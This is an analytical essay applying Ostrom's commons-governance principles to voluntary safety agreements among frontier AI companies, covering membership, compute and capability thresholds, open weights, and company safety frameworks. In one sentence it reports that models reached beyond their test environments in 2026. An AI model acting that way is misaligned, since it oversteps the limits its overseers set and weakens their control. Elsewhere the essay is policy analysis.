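Switching between resources can make the argument for a commons look stronger than it is. The companies clearly share published safety knowledge, but they can't use it up. They may be using up the margin for accidents, but nobody has measured it. *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (2021) raises a different difficulty. Herders who share a pasture are all in the same position, but the dilemma in that paper involves three different parties: society, a company, and an AI developer who belongs to society but works for the company. The paper concludes that the tragedy of the commons does not fit. However,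 it is about the conflicts that individual employees face, so the companies could still have a commons among themselves.

Every extra cow on a shared pasture eats grass, but not every model release reduces the margin of safety. Most new models cause no serious accident, and some may widen the margin by helping defenders repair software. Criminals and developers outside any agreement can also narrow it, whatever the companies do. Carelessness still increases expected harm even when nothing goes wrong, as drunk driving does on nights without a crash.

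Some AI companies depend on public tolerance more than others. Ostrom thought users were more likely to organise if they got a major part of their income from the resource, since otherwise the effort might not be worth it. AI companies earn money by selling access to models, and they need public tolerance to keep doing so. Barnett and King noted in 2008 that US regulators had approved no new nuclear plants since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. A similar reaction against AI would threaten the survival of Anthropic or OpenAI, whereas Google and Meta could fall back on advertising. Anthropic lists the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the risks to investors.

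The companies would also find it hard to tell if the margin for accidents was shrinking. Ostrom's list of favourable conditions includes reliable, inexpensive indicators of the state of the resource. Farmers can look at the water in the canal, and AI companies can track their industry's reputation through opinion polls, but they have no similar indicator for the margin for accidents. A year without a disaster may be due to care or luck. Ostrom described the same problem in fisheries with erratic stocks, where even scientists struggle to tell overfishing from chance. She also expected users to organise only after they had noticed substantial scarcity, which may be too late if conditions change quickly.

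The analogy therefore works best for reputation, because the companies depend on it and can see when it declines. The margin for accidents matters more than reputation to everyone else, but the companies can barely see it and would bear only part of the loss. Self-regulation is more likely to prevent failures that embarrass the industry than failures that mainly harm outsiders.

### Other uses of Ostrom in work on AI

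Most writers who apply the word "commons" to AI use it in a different sense, for data, computing power or models that a group deliberately pools. Garrido-Merchán surveys such arrangements and sorts them in a grid of five resource layers (data, computing power, models, knowledge and evaluation, and energy) and Ostrom's eight principles. One example is the BigScience workshop, a collaboration that built openly licensed language models on publicly funded supercomputers. Another is a group of hospitals that train a model together without pooling their patients' records. Garrido-Merchán rates this type of consortium strong on boundaries, monitoring and members' say in the rules, and weak on graduated sanctions.

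Garrido-Merchán claims that all five layers qualify as commons because each can deteriorate without upkeep. Copying a dataset doesn't diminish it, but cleaning, documenting and hosting it require scarce labour and equipment. This test is loose, since a weather forecast also needs staff and computers and is still a public good. Garrido-Merchán also claims that the arrangements that last pool several layers at once. Power stays concentrated if anyone may download a model but only a few companies own the computers needed to run it.

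His definition covers resources that a community holds together under its own rules. It excludes resources that one owner controls privately, which are most of what frontier AI companies have. These companies don't want to pool their models, so the question is whether they can restrain one another while keeping the models private. Evidence that hospitals can govern a shared model well doesn't help much in predicting whether rival companies will delay a profitable release.

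*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) applies Ostrom's principles in a mathematical model of firms that employ AI agents, which are systems that pursue goals with some independence. The model uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology to divide the change in average performance into parts due to competition between groups and competition within them. Harré splits the within-group part into competition among people, competition among AI agents, and the effects of people and agents on each other. Competition inside a firm can reward selfish behaviour, while competition between firms often rewards those whose members cooperate. Harré calls Ostrom's principles "alignment operators" because they change interactions within an organisation to reward cooperation.

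This is a theory about keeping people and AI agents working towards an organisation's goals. It could help a company control its own systems, but rivalry between companies is a separate problem. A company whose staff and agents cooperate perfectly may simply be better at releasing a model before its competitors.

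## How well the principles predict success and how far they carry over

A gap in the self-regulation of AI companies, such as a lack of graduated sanctions, is worrying only if groups with the same gap tend to fail. Ostrom had too few cases to measure how often such groups fail. Two later research teams tested her principles on a much larger set of communities.

### Success with and without each principle

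In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) examined 91 studies published after Ostrom's book that bore on the principles, whether or not they mentioned them. Two people scored each study's support for the principles from 1 to 5, and the team used the lower score where they disagreed. The average was 3.73, where 4 meant moderate support. Nine mainly theoretical studies averaged only 2.33, so much of the criticism came from theory rather than from evidence that the principles had failed.

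The studies described 77 cases in enough detail to code. For each, the team recorded which principles the community met and whether it had managed its resource successfully over the long term. They split three principles in two, because each combined conditions that a community could meet separately. The table shows how many communities succeeded with and without each of the resulting 11 features. The totals vary because many case descriptions leave out some features.

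| Feature | Successes where present | Successes where absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear boundaries:** who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| **Clear boundaries:** where the resource ends | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| **Rules that fit:** limits suit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| **Rules that fit:** costs in proportion to benefits | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| **A say for those bound** | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
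| **Monitoring:** someone checks | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| **Monitoring:** the monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| **Graduated sanctions** | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| **Cheap dispute settlement** | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| **Freedom to organise** | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| **Nested layers** | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

Communities that lacked any one of the features did worse than those that had it, but the difference was much larger for some features than for others. It was largest for the two halves of "rules that fit" and for accountable monitors, although each of those comparisons is based on fewer than 40 cases. It was smallest for nested layers, where it fell just short of statistical significance at the usual 5 per cent level.

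Two forests in Nepal show why it matters who the monitors answer to. At Jylachitti, the households that used the forest hired, paid and supervised two guards. At Dhulikhel, local authorities paid the guards and the users did not supervise them. By the end of the study, people at Dhulikhel were starting to take too much timber.

Cox and colleagues proposed that future work divide monitoring differently, into watching the users and watching the resource. A group can do one without the other. For example, AI companies could all pass their audits while nobody measured whether the world was becoming less able to absorb an accident.

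### Combinations of principles

A community that lacks one feature often lacks others too, so the rows of the table cannot simply be added up. Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, recoded 69 of the same cases to see which features occur together. They also used a stricter definition of success, which required that the resource had not deteriorated and that its users had no serious problems of conflict or trust. By that definition, 39 communities succeeded and 30 failed.

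The successful communities had 8.7 of the 11 features on average, and the failures had 4.3. Among communities with fewer than six features, 30 per cent of the irrigation systems succeeded, 20 per cent of the forests and none of the fisheries. Among those with ten or eleven, the figures were 86, 83 and 100 per cent. (The paper's text puts success at 100 per cent for this whole group, which fits only the fisheries.)

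The team then used qualitative comparative analysis to look for combinations of features. This method applies logic to find sets of conditions that cases with the same outcome share. Only 27 cases had the complete information it requires. Four combinations were associated with success. Most included clear resource boundaries, contributions in proportion to benefits, accountable monitors and cheap dispute settlement, and each included five or six other features. Graduated sanctions appeared in three of the four. Most failures lacked graduated sanctions, accountable monitors and both halves of "rules that fit".

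One missing principle is little reason to expect failure, since a community could succeed without graduated sanctions if it had nearly all the other principles. The absence of many principles is a strong warning.

### Limits of the evidence

These are correlations, and the cause may run the other way. Cox and colleagues cite a statistical study of 95 community forests in India in which forests with guards were in worse condition than those without. The study's explanation was that villagers hired guards because their forests were already in trouble.

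Mutual vulnerability may also explain both the principles and the success. Singleton and Taylor argued in 1992 that Ostrom's successful groups were all communities of mutually vulnerable people, and that this was why they managed to set up such institutions. AI companies are only partly in that position, because a rival's scandal can hurt them but its success can too.

Both teams relied on other researchers' descriptions, and researchers who knew Ostrom's list might have found her principles because they were looking for them. There is no sign of this in the scores, since studies that never mentioned the list were slightly more favourable than those that did (3.97 against 3.60). Missing information is a bigger problem. Baggio and colleagues could not tell whether graduated sanctions were present in 21 of their 69 cases. They also coded some cases differently from Cox and colleagues, and they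 had only snapshots of institutions that change over time.

Both samples come from published research on communities that already had some shared arrangement, so they probably under-represent groups that never managed to organise.

A group can also write a principle into its rules without following it. Three forest communities in the Indian state of Maharashtra all had graduated penalties in their rules, but only the successful one applied them strictly. Likewise, a penalty in an AI body's charter should count for little until the body has imposed it.

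The evidence for self-government in general is better controlled. *Revisiting the Commons* (Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, 1999) reports a comparison of 97 farmer-owned irrigation systems in Nepal with 21 government-owned ones. The government systems had modern concrete and steel headworks, while the farmers built theirs from mud, stone and trees. Yet fields at the far end of the farmers' canals produced the equivalent of 2.4 full seasons of crops a year, against 1.8 in the government systems. Government ownership was still associated with poorer water delivery after the researchers controlled for size, slope, farmers' incomes and other water sources. This supports self-government, but it doesn't test the eight principles one by one.

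Ostrom warned against treating any set of institutions as a panacea. In *Challenge of Common Pool Resources* (2008), she passed on a worldwide ecosystem review's advice to policymakers to avoid standardised solutions. By then she was calling for diagnostic methods to identify the combinations of conditions that matter in a particular setting.

### From villages to the globe

All this evidence comes from communities that manage a local resource. In *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons*, McGinnis and Ostrom (1996) argued that the evidence was still relevant to international cooperation. They wrote that many local and global problems are alike in substance, and that users face situations with a similar underlying logic despite the difference in scale.

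Three years later Ostrom and colleagues were more cautious. They listed six obstacles to governing global resources:

- **Larger numbers.** More participants make it harder to organise, agree on rules and enforce them.
- **Cultural diversity.** People with different backgrounds and levels of wealth find it harder to identify shared interests.
- **Linked resources.** Global systems affect one another, as climate and biodiversity do.
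- **Faster change.** Past lessons apply less and less to current problems.
- **Unanimity.** Countries join treaties only if they choose to, so some can hold out for special privileges.
- **Only one globe.** People who ruined a local resource could once move elsewhere, but nobody can move to another planet.

Stern (2011), in *Design principles for global commons*, assessed which of the eight principles would work for global resources and the risks of new technologies. He rejected only clear boundaries, and thought that rules suited to ecological conditions might be possible. He kept the other six but changed several. In his version, everyone with a stake should have a meaningful say in making the rules, because the people who degrade a global resource are often not those who suffer from it. Monitors should be independent of the main users, who know most about their own use but have a reason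 to under-report it. Governments should actively help smaller groups make rules instead of just leaving them alone.

Stern also added four principles: invest in science, combine scientific analysis with broad public deliberation, plan for institutions to change, and use several types of institution. Stern emphasized science partly because users may act on the most optimistic forecast when the facts are uncertain. An AI company with inconclusive safety tests faces the same temptation, although Anthropic resisted it by releasing Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards.

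Not every obstacle applies to every global resource. Rozas and colleagues (2021), quoted at length in P2P Foundation's *Design Principles for Global Commons*, checked whether Stern's differences between local and global commons hold for Wikipedia and large open-source software projects. They dropped two of the differences, because using an encyclopaedia does not wear it out and because these communities do learn from experience.

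### The six obstacles in frontier AI

The number of participants is much less of a problem for frontier AI than for the climate. Six companies signed the White House accord and 20 signed the Seoul commitments, far fewer than the 15,000 users in Ostrom's largest case. The leading companies also deal with one another often, through the Frontier Model Forum and the regular meetings promised in the accord. Ostrom and colleagues thought that people who can identify one another are more likely to develop trust and norms of restraint. But an AI accident could harm billions of people, most of whom have no part in these meetings.

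Cultural diversity depends on who takes part. The accord's signatories are all American, whereas the Seoul group was international. A small American group would agree on rules more easily, but it would leave out developers whose models could do just as much harm.

Unanimity is hard to achieve because companies, like countries, have so far joined agreements only by choice. Microsoft and Amazon, for example, stayed out of the accord. A company that holds out can ask for weaker rules in exchange for joining. Unlike countries, however, companies are subject to governments, which can pass laws that bind every company on their territory.

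Links between systems make the danger harder to judge. The damage a model can do depends partly on defences maintained by people outside the industry, such as the engineers who repair software in hospitals and power stations. A test of the model alone will not detect changes in those defences.

Rapid change in AI is a more serious obstacle. Törbel's rule of 1517 stayed useful for centuries because the amount of hay a cow needs barely changed. The youngest of Ostrom's lasting institutions had more than 100 years to correct its rules, while an AI company may replace its models before anyone has learned whether the rules for the previous ones worked.

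Secrecy slows learning further. AI companies keep many of their unreleased models and failures secret, so they may learn nothing from one another's mistakes. Ostrom and colleagues hoped that widely believed data would help build trust in global agreements, and noted that a resource that is hard to measure is hard to manage at any scale.

### Learning when there is only one globe

The last obstacle threatens the way Ostrom's communities learned, which was by trying out rules and changing those that failed. Ostrom and colleagues point out that when many groups do this side by side, each one is still as likely to make a mistake, but a disaster that strikes all of them becomes much less likely.

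Letting groups experiment with their own rules protects people only if one group's failure does not harm the others. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose ten villages each try their own rules, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of ruining its forest. On average one forest is lost, and the other villages can learn from it. The chance of losing all ten is one in ten billion. If ten AI companies each try their own safety rules, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster that affects everyone, the chance of at least one such disaster is 65 per cent.

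Online communities are closer to the villages than AI companies are. *Designing for Participation and Change in Digital Institutions* (Frey, Keegan and Krafft, 2019) discusses settings such as amateur servers for the video game Minecraft, where many groups can try different rules. If it is easy to start a community and to move between communities, members can leave one that is badly run, but people could not escape an AI company's catastrophic mistake by leaving.

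Irreversible harm also weakens the case for lenient first penalties, because that case depends on the group being able to survive the first breach. Some AI decisions are already hard to reverse. For example, a company that has published a model's weights cannot recall the copies others have made.

This argument has limits, because most AI failures so far have been small enough to learn from. The models that reached beyond their test environments in 2026 did not cause a global disaster, and their developers signed the accord within months. Trial and error can improve rules against failures that are visible and repairable, but it offers little protection against a disaster that comes without smaller failures first. Nobody knows whether the worst AI failures would come without such warnings.

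### A diagnostic list or a forecast

Cox and colleagues recommend a "probabilistic, rather than deterministic" reading of the principles, and Baggio and colleagues regard them as a first diagnostic tool. On this view, a missing principle is a reason to look for something else that serves the same purpose. In one district of Zimbabwe, for example, villagers preferred negotiating agreements over water to punishing one another. The village that seemed to manage its water best also had a lot of shared work and social events. An AI body without penalties might similarly get by if courts, insurers or large customers punished careless companies, but if none of them did, the lack of penalties would be a real weakness.

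Garrido-Merchán also treats governing AI resources as a design problem. Using the principles this way requires only that villages and AI companies both need some way to notice breaches, respond to them and change rules that don't work.

Forecasting whether a new industry body will succeed requires much more than the findings of Baggio and colleagues. In their study, 57 per cent of communities succeeded, but that share depends on which communities researchers had written about, so it is not a new body's starting chance of success. How much each principle matters may also depend on the setting. Nested layers had the weakest link with success in the local cases, but they could matter more where one company's mistake can harm people in every country.

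An AI body with only four of the 11 features would resemble the communities that failed, but that resemblance is not enough to calculate how likely it would be to fail. The record of self-regulation in the chemical, nuclear and securities industries is a better guide to what rival companies do when restraint costs them money.

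## Clear boundaries

Ostrom's first principle requires a group to know who may use its resource and where the resource ends. Törbel met both requirements. Its articles kept outsiders off the common pasture, and an inventory recorded the land's borders.

Clear boundaries around the resource and clear rules about who may use it both protect people who limit their own use. A herder who keeps a cow at home expects more grass next summer, but has no reason to do so if a stranger's cow will eat it. In the cases Cox and colleagues studied, communities without clear rules about who could use the resource rarely succeeded.

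Developers outside an agreement can erase its benefit to members. In the earlier example of five companies and a safety test, if all five run the test, each gives up a profit of 10 and avoids harm of 20, so each gains 10. But outsiders may win the customers who would not wait, and do some of the harm that the five avoided. If outsiders replace a quarter of that harm, each member's gain falls to 5. If they replace half, the gain disappears, and if they replace more, the five would do better without an agreement.

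### Who belongs to the group

The four main efforts cover different sets of companies:

| | Frontier Model Forum | Seoul commitments | White House accord | SAFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, Google, OpenAI** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Planning it |
| **Meta** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not expected in first round |
| **Amazon, Microsoft** | Yes | Yes | No | Undecided |
| **Nvidia, xAI** | No | Yes | Yes | Undecided |
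| **12 others, including Mistral and Zhipu** | No | Yes | No | Undecided |
| **Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot** | No | No | No | Undecided |

Each list except SAFA's is clear by itself, but together they don't define one group. Only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI appear in every column. Nvidia and xAI promised the same controls as the accord's other signatories, but they aren't members of the Forum, so they have no part in its agreement to share warnings.

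Törbel also barred anyone not on its list of rights holders from grazing cows on the pasture. The AI lists only record which companies have accepted some rules, and these agreements don't stop a developer that is on none of the lists from releasing whatever it likes.

### Microsoft, Amazon and Meta

The accord's membership owes a lot to personal contacts. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) traces the idea to a conversation between Mark Zuckerberg and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, who sat together at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg discussed it with Jensen Huang and sent round a draft before the White House lunch on 29 September, and Huang helped to gather support among the guests. The lunch had 31 guests, according to *Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg among 31 guests* (Stanciuc, 2026).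 Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended, but neither company signed.

Their reasons are unclear. They don't seem to object to voluntary agreements in general, since both were among the seven companies that made commitments to the White House in 2023. Weeks earlier, Microsoft had also taken part in talks where government officials showed several companies a framework for vetting models before release (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The large amount of computing that both companies rent to other AI developers doesn't explain much either, because Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, signed. They may not have wanted to sign a text drafted by a competitor at a few days' notice, but this is a guess.

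The gap is smaller than it looks in one respect. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI and Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic, so the accord covers the strongest models the two companies sell to their customers, but not the models they build themselves.

Meta, by contrast, is in the accord but was not in SAFA's first plans. Li attributes this partly to the vague definition of a frontier model. Politics may also have played a part. Zuckerberg and Huang had publicly opposed a plan for an AI regulator run jointly by government and industry, and the plan stalled. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government did anything more.

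Those three companies were already used to working without the others. They had discussed a standards body before Dario Amodei called publicly for joint work on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. So two partly overlapping groups formed in the same month, one around a planned authority and the other around a short text by Meta's chief executive.

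### The followers

All the accord's signatories are American. Days after the signing, The Star reported that Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (*Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

The Seoul commitments include three Chinese developers, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, but not the three that most worry Washington. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) names these as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, and describes their releases as "uncomfortably close" to the American frontier. Their models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the strongest public American models by some months. They are further behind the real frontier, because the American companies have stronger models that they have not released.

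Mistral is the main European follower. It signed the Seoul commitments and publishes the weights of many of its models. It still trails the best Chinese models.

The boundary is inconsistent. For example, Amazon, which also builds its own models, belongs to the Forum and signed the commitments at Seoul but did not join the accord.

### Where the frontier begins

The second part of the principle is harder to meet. Nobody can draw a boundary around the world's margin for accidents, which is why Stern dropped clear boundaries from his list for global resources. AI agreements and laws instead try to identify the models that could use up a lot of that margin, based on their training compute, capabilities or cost.

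**Computing** is the easiest of these to measure. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's 2025 frontier AI law sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. A developer knows roughly how many operations its model will need before training starts, so it can prepare in time.

A common rule of thumb estimates training compute at six operations per parameter per token, where a token is a word or part of a word in the training text. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the Californian one. Yet DeepSeek built R1 on V3, and in January 2025 R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several reasoning tests.

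Better methods keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the requirement for language models had halved about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need 10²⁵ in a little over two years, so developers will be able to reach it without crossing California's threshold. Meanwhile, as computers get cheaper, more models that are far from the frontier will cross that threshold.

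Developers can also avoid the threshold on purpose. They can train a small model on a large model's answers, which gives it some of the large model's ability with far less computation. Or they can let a trained model reason for longer before it answers, which improves the results without adding to the computation counted in training. The European Commission can designate models that fall below its threshold, but only after someone notices them.

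A boundary based on **capability** is closer to what matters. But the Forum and the 2023 White House commitments define the frontier relative to the best existing models, so they don't cover companies that only catch up. A model released in 2027 that equals the best of 2026 would not count as frontier, even if the 2026 model needed strict safeguards and the new one has none.

Safety frameworks avoid this problem when they name particular dangerous abilities, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is equally dangerous whether it is the first such model or the tenth. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of published frameworks, found capability thresholds in nine of them: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. But the companies measure ability differently. Magic and xAI rely heavily on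 benchmark scores, unlike most of the others, while Nvidia and Cohere concentrate on risks in particular fields of use. The same model could therefore exceed one company's threshold but not another's. A company can also stay below its own threshold by not testing thoroughly.

SAFA's plan to develop common benchmarks could fix much of this. Its testers could run these benchmarks on outsiders' models without permission once those models were public, but not before release, when a test is most useful.

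**Spending** thresholds are one way to spare small companies. A 2024 California bill would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing in part that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. The cost of a model also depends on what is counted. DeepSeek's figure of about $5.6 million for V3 covered the final training run but not the earlier research and experiments. California's current law instead reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a start-up with little revenue can build a very capable model and avoid those duties.

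The US government has instead chosen to keep its boundary secret. Forlini reported in August 2026 that the White House had no plans to publish its voluntary framework for vetting models, and that only selected companies would know the details. Secrecy makes it harder to design a model that falls just short of the threshold, but a developer outside that group can't tell which side of the threshold it is on. Fortune found that companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit their models, although the framework appeared to exclude such models. Smaller labs feared that the arrangement would entrench the leaders. Others noted that the exclusion might help companies trying to catch up, because they would face fewer obstacles.

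Combining two measures would work better than relying on either alone. The amount of computing used to train a model can show in advance which models need close examination, and tests of dangerous abilities can then determine which ones need safeguards, whoever built them. Both thresholds would have to be public and revised at least once a year.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Open weights leave a gap in any of these boundaries. A company that sells access to a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, block a customer, add a filter or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it has none of these controls over the copies other people have downloaded. Users can also retrain a copy to remove its safeguards, often for a tiny fraction of what the model cost to build.

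A developer that releases a model through a paid service can still withdraw it, much as an owner in Törbel can fetch back an extra cow sent to the pasture. If the developer publishes the model's weights, anyone can get a copy. The number of users is then unknown, and the developer that agreed to the rules no longer controls how the model is used.

Someone who steals unpublished weights can do the same damage as someone who downloads published ones, so keeping a model closed depends on its developer's security. METR found measures to protect weights in 11 frameworks and capability thresholds in nine.

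Open release lets independent researchers study a model closely and lets a hospital run it without sending patients' records to anyone. Most open models are also too weak to cause a disaster. But outsiders can examine an open model most thoroughly once its weights are public, and if they then find that it is dangerous, it is too late to restrict who can use it.

### Whether the leaders are enough

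There is a reasonable case for starting with the five or six leading companies. New dangers will usually appear in their models first, and so few companies can agree far more easily than 20. If they find a model is good at breaking into computers, they can hold it back while engineers repair the most important software. Models from developers who are further behind will then do less harm when they arrive. Waiting for Chinese and open-weight developers to agree might mean having no rules in the meantime.

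But "in the meantime" lasts only a few months. Suppose the followers are eight months behind. The leaders could spend six weeks on extra testing and still be well ahead, but if they paused for a year, the followers would overtake them, and the models on sale would then come from developers that had accepted none of the rules. Each leader knows this, so each has a reason to end a long pause early. Joining the accord doesn't change how far behind the followers are, although one signatory, Nvidia, could affect this because it makes the chips that many of them want. The accord covers Nvidia's control of its own models but contains no requirements about its customers.

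The value of a few months' lead depends on the danger. It may be enough time to repair widely used software, since engineers can fix many flaws in a few months once they know about them. It helps much less against a model that helps people make biological weapons, because vaccines and other defences take years to build up, and the protection ends permanently if one follower publishes its model's weights. A closed group of leaders can therefore do useful work on testing and on dangers that defenders can address quickly. For dangers that last longer than its lead, the group would have to bring in the followers, or governments would have to impose binding rules on them.

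## Rules that fit and who makes them

Developers outside an agreement are more likely to join if its rules suit their situation and they can help change them. Ostrom's second principle is about whether rules fit local conditions and whether burdens match benefits, and her third is about whether the people bound by the rules can help change them. The two support each other because users often know things about their resource that an outsider writing the rules would miss.

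### The fishing grounds of Alanya

About 100 fishers worked the coastal waters of Alanya, in southern Turkey, mostly in boats with crews of two or three. Some fishing spots were far better than others, and in the early 1970s the fishers fought over the best ones, sometimes violently. Members of the local cooperative began trying out ways to share the spots, and after more than ten years they had the system that Ostrom describes in *Governing the Commons*.

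Each September the fishers listed every licensed fisher, including those outside the cooperative, and every named fishing spot. The spots were far enough apart that nets at one did not block fish from reaching the next. Everyone drew lots for a starting spot. Each boat then moved one spot east every day from September to January, and one spot west every day from January to May. The fish migrated in the opposite direction to the boats in both seasons, so the rotation gave every boat an equal chance at them.

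An official in Ankara could hardly have designed this system, since it depended on knowing where the fish swam and how far apart to set the nets. One weakness was that it did not limit how many licensed fishers could take part, and Ostrom classed it as fragile.

Alanya's rules fitted the fishing grounds and were the same for every boat. AI companies have instead written rules that fit each company.

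### One danger, three thresholds

Each company writes a safety framework for its own models and products, so companies treat the same danger differently. This table compares how three of them dealt with cyber attacks in their 2025 frameworks.

| | What a model must be able to do | What the company promises |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** (April) | *High:* automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. *Critical:* do much more, such as exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help | *High:* safeguards before release. *Critical:* safeguards during development too |
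| **Google DeepMind** (September) | Give enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Stronger security for the weights, and a review before release of whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| **Meta** (February) | Help bring about a named disaster, such as an automated break-in to a large company's fully patched network | No release if the help is significant, and no further development if only this model makes the disaster possible, unless Meta can reduce the risk |

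Suppose a model can break into thousands of small firms with poor security but fails against well-defended networks. It would not match Meta's example or meet the first of OpenAI's two tests for "High", although it might meet the second. It could cross Google DeepMind's threshold, because many small losses can add up to severe harm.

Some differences between companies' rules are reasonable. A company that publishes its model's weights cannot add a filter later, so it needs to be more certain that the model is safe before release than a company that sells access. But a hospital suffers the same damage whichever company's model broke into its computers. It would make more sense for companies to use the same thresholds and tailor only their safeguards.

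*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy plan, proposes that US government agencies set common hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. This approach is based on how the Department of Energy sorts nuclear facilities by hazard. The agencies would publish the levels within six months.

That is very fast for a field that cannot yet measure its hazards well. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that models soon get top marks on benchmarks, that test results have uncertainty nobody reports, and that a certificate can go out of date because the systems keep changing. Different thresholds might help companies find out which ones work, as Alanya's fishers did by experiment, but only if the companies compare results. A provisional common scale, with a fixed date for revising it, would have some of the benefits of both approaches.

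### Who pays for restraint

The other half of the second principle, which is about fairness, had one of the strongest links with success in the cases Cox and colleagues studied.

Testing costs burden small companies most. Suppose a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities costs $20 million. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of it on the tests, while a start-up with $100 million would spend 20 per cent.

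Delay hurts the leading companies more than their rivals. Under the voluntary framework the White House showed companies in August 2026, a developer can hand over a model for up to 30 days before release, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). If a new model stays ahead of its rivals for six months, a 30-day wait takes up a sixth of that time. The company's own staff may also have only limited access to the model during the review, which would slow research that relies on it. Open-weight developers apparently face neither problem. But some of them fear that customers will prefer closed models with the government's approval, so the leaders may also benefit from the review.

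Safety frameworks burden careful companies more than careless ones of the same size. A company that tests thoroughly for dangerous abilities is more likely to find them, and its own framework then requires it to add safeguards or delay release. A rival that runs a few easy tests can release its model on time.

People outside the industry may gain more from restraint than any company does, but they pay nothing towards it directly. One could argue that taxpayers should therefore fund much of the testing. The opposite view is that a company that creates a danger should pay to control it, as factories pay to clean their waste. Törbel took the second approach by charging owners according to how many cattle they sent up the mountain. A fee based on the computing used to train a model would be roughly equivalent and spare most small developers. Under the White House accord, each signatory pays for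 its own controls. SAFA's founders had announced no scale of fees by late September.

### Who wrote the accord and the plan for SAFA

The account that Mark Zuckerberg drafted the White House accord comes from anonymous sources, but quite a few of them agree. Gold (2026) reported it first in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*. According to Stan, Gold had one source and two others who confirmed the story, and Politico then found five people familiar with the meeting who described Zuckerberg as the chief architect. Two of the five said Jensen Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment to Politico.

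The idea came up at a state dinner about a week before the signing. The heads of the other companies could suggest changes or refuse to sign, so nobody imposed the text on them. But they had little time to negotiate, and Zuckerberg wanted an accord that "the whole industry could come to". A text that every company will sign within days is unlikely to contain many requirements that any of them finds burdensome.

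The companies were also constrained in what they could agree on. Austin (2026) recounts in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that, in the weeks before the lunch, Trump had threatened to use the government's criminal and regulatory powers against AI companies that tried to slow development. This may help explain why the accord has rules for audits but none for pausing.

Access to the president was also unequal. Earlier in September, Zuckerberg reportedly telephoned Trump about a proposed AI regulator (Constantin, 2026, *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*). A start-up that objected to the same plan would have found it much harder to reach the president.

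Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump compared the accord to a constitution. Constitutions usually include a procedure for amending them. The accord commits its signatories to meet regularly and write standards, but its one-page text, as reported, has no procedure for resolving their disagreements.

SAFA began with an even smaller group. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI held talks, and their working group then drew up the plan and considered who should lead it. Ostrom's third principle does not rule this out, because it concerns changing rules, and a few founders often write the first version. SAFA would come close to meeting the principle if later members get a real vote, so that a developer joining in 2028, for example, could help revise the benchmark that brought it under SAFA's rules. If the three founders keep control of the benchmark,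 that developer would have to follow rules set by its competitors.

### Frameworks that companies rewrite alone

A company can change its own safety framework without anyone else's consent. Three leading developers have used this freedom to make some of their promises depend on what their rivals do.

When OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, it added a clause allowing it to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable ones. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI did, so its own safeguards would achieve less. It may lower them only if it first confirms that the danger has really changed, announces the adjustment publicly, judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keeps its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

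Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 contains a similar warning. It recommends some safeguards for the whole industry because they do much less good if only one company adopts them. It also says that Google's use of them may depend on whether others follow.

Anthropic made the biggest change. Its original policy, of September 2023, set capability levels and the safeguards required at each. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not have adequate safeguards ready before a model reached the next level. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this policy with a version that no longer commits it to pausing unilaterally.

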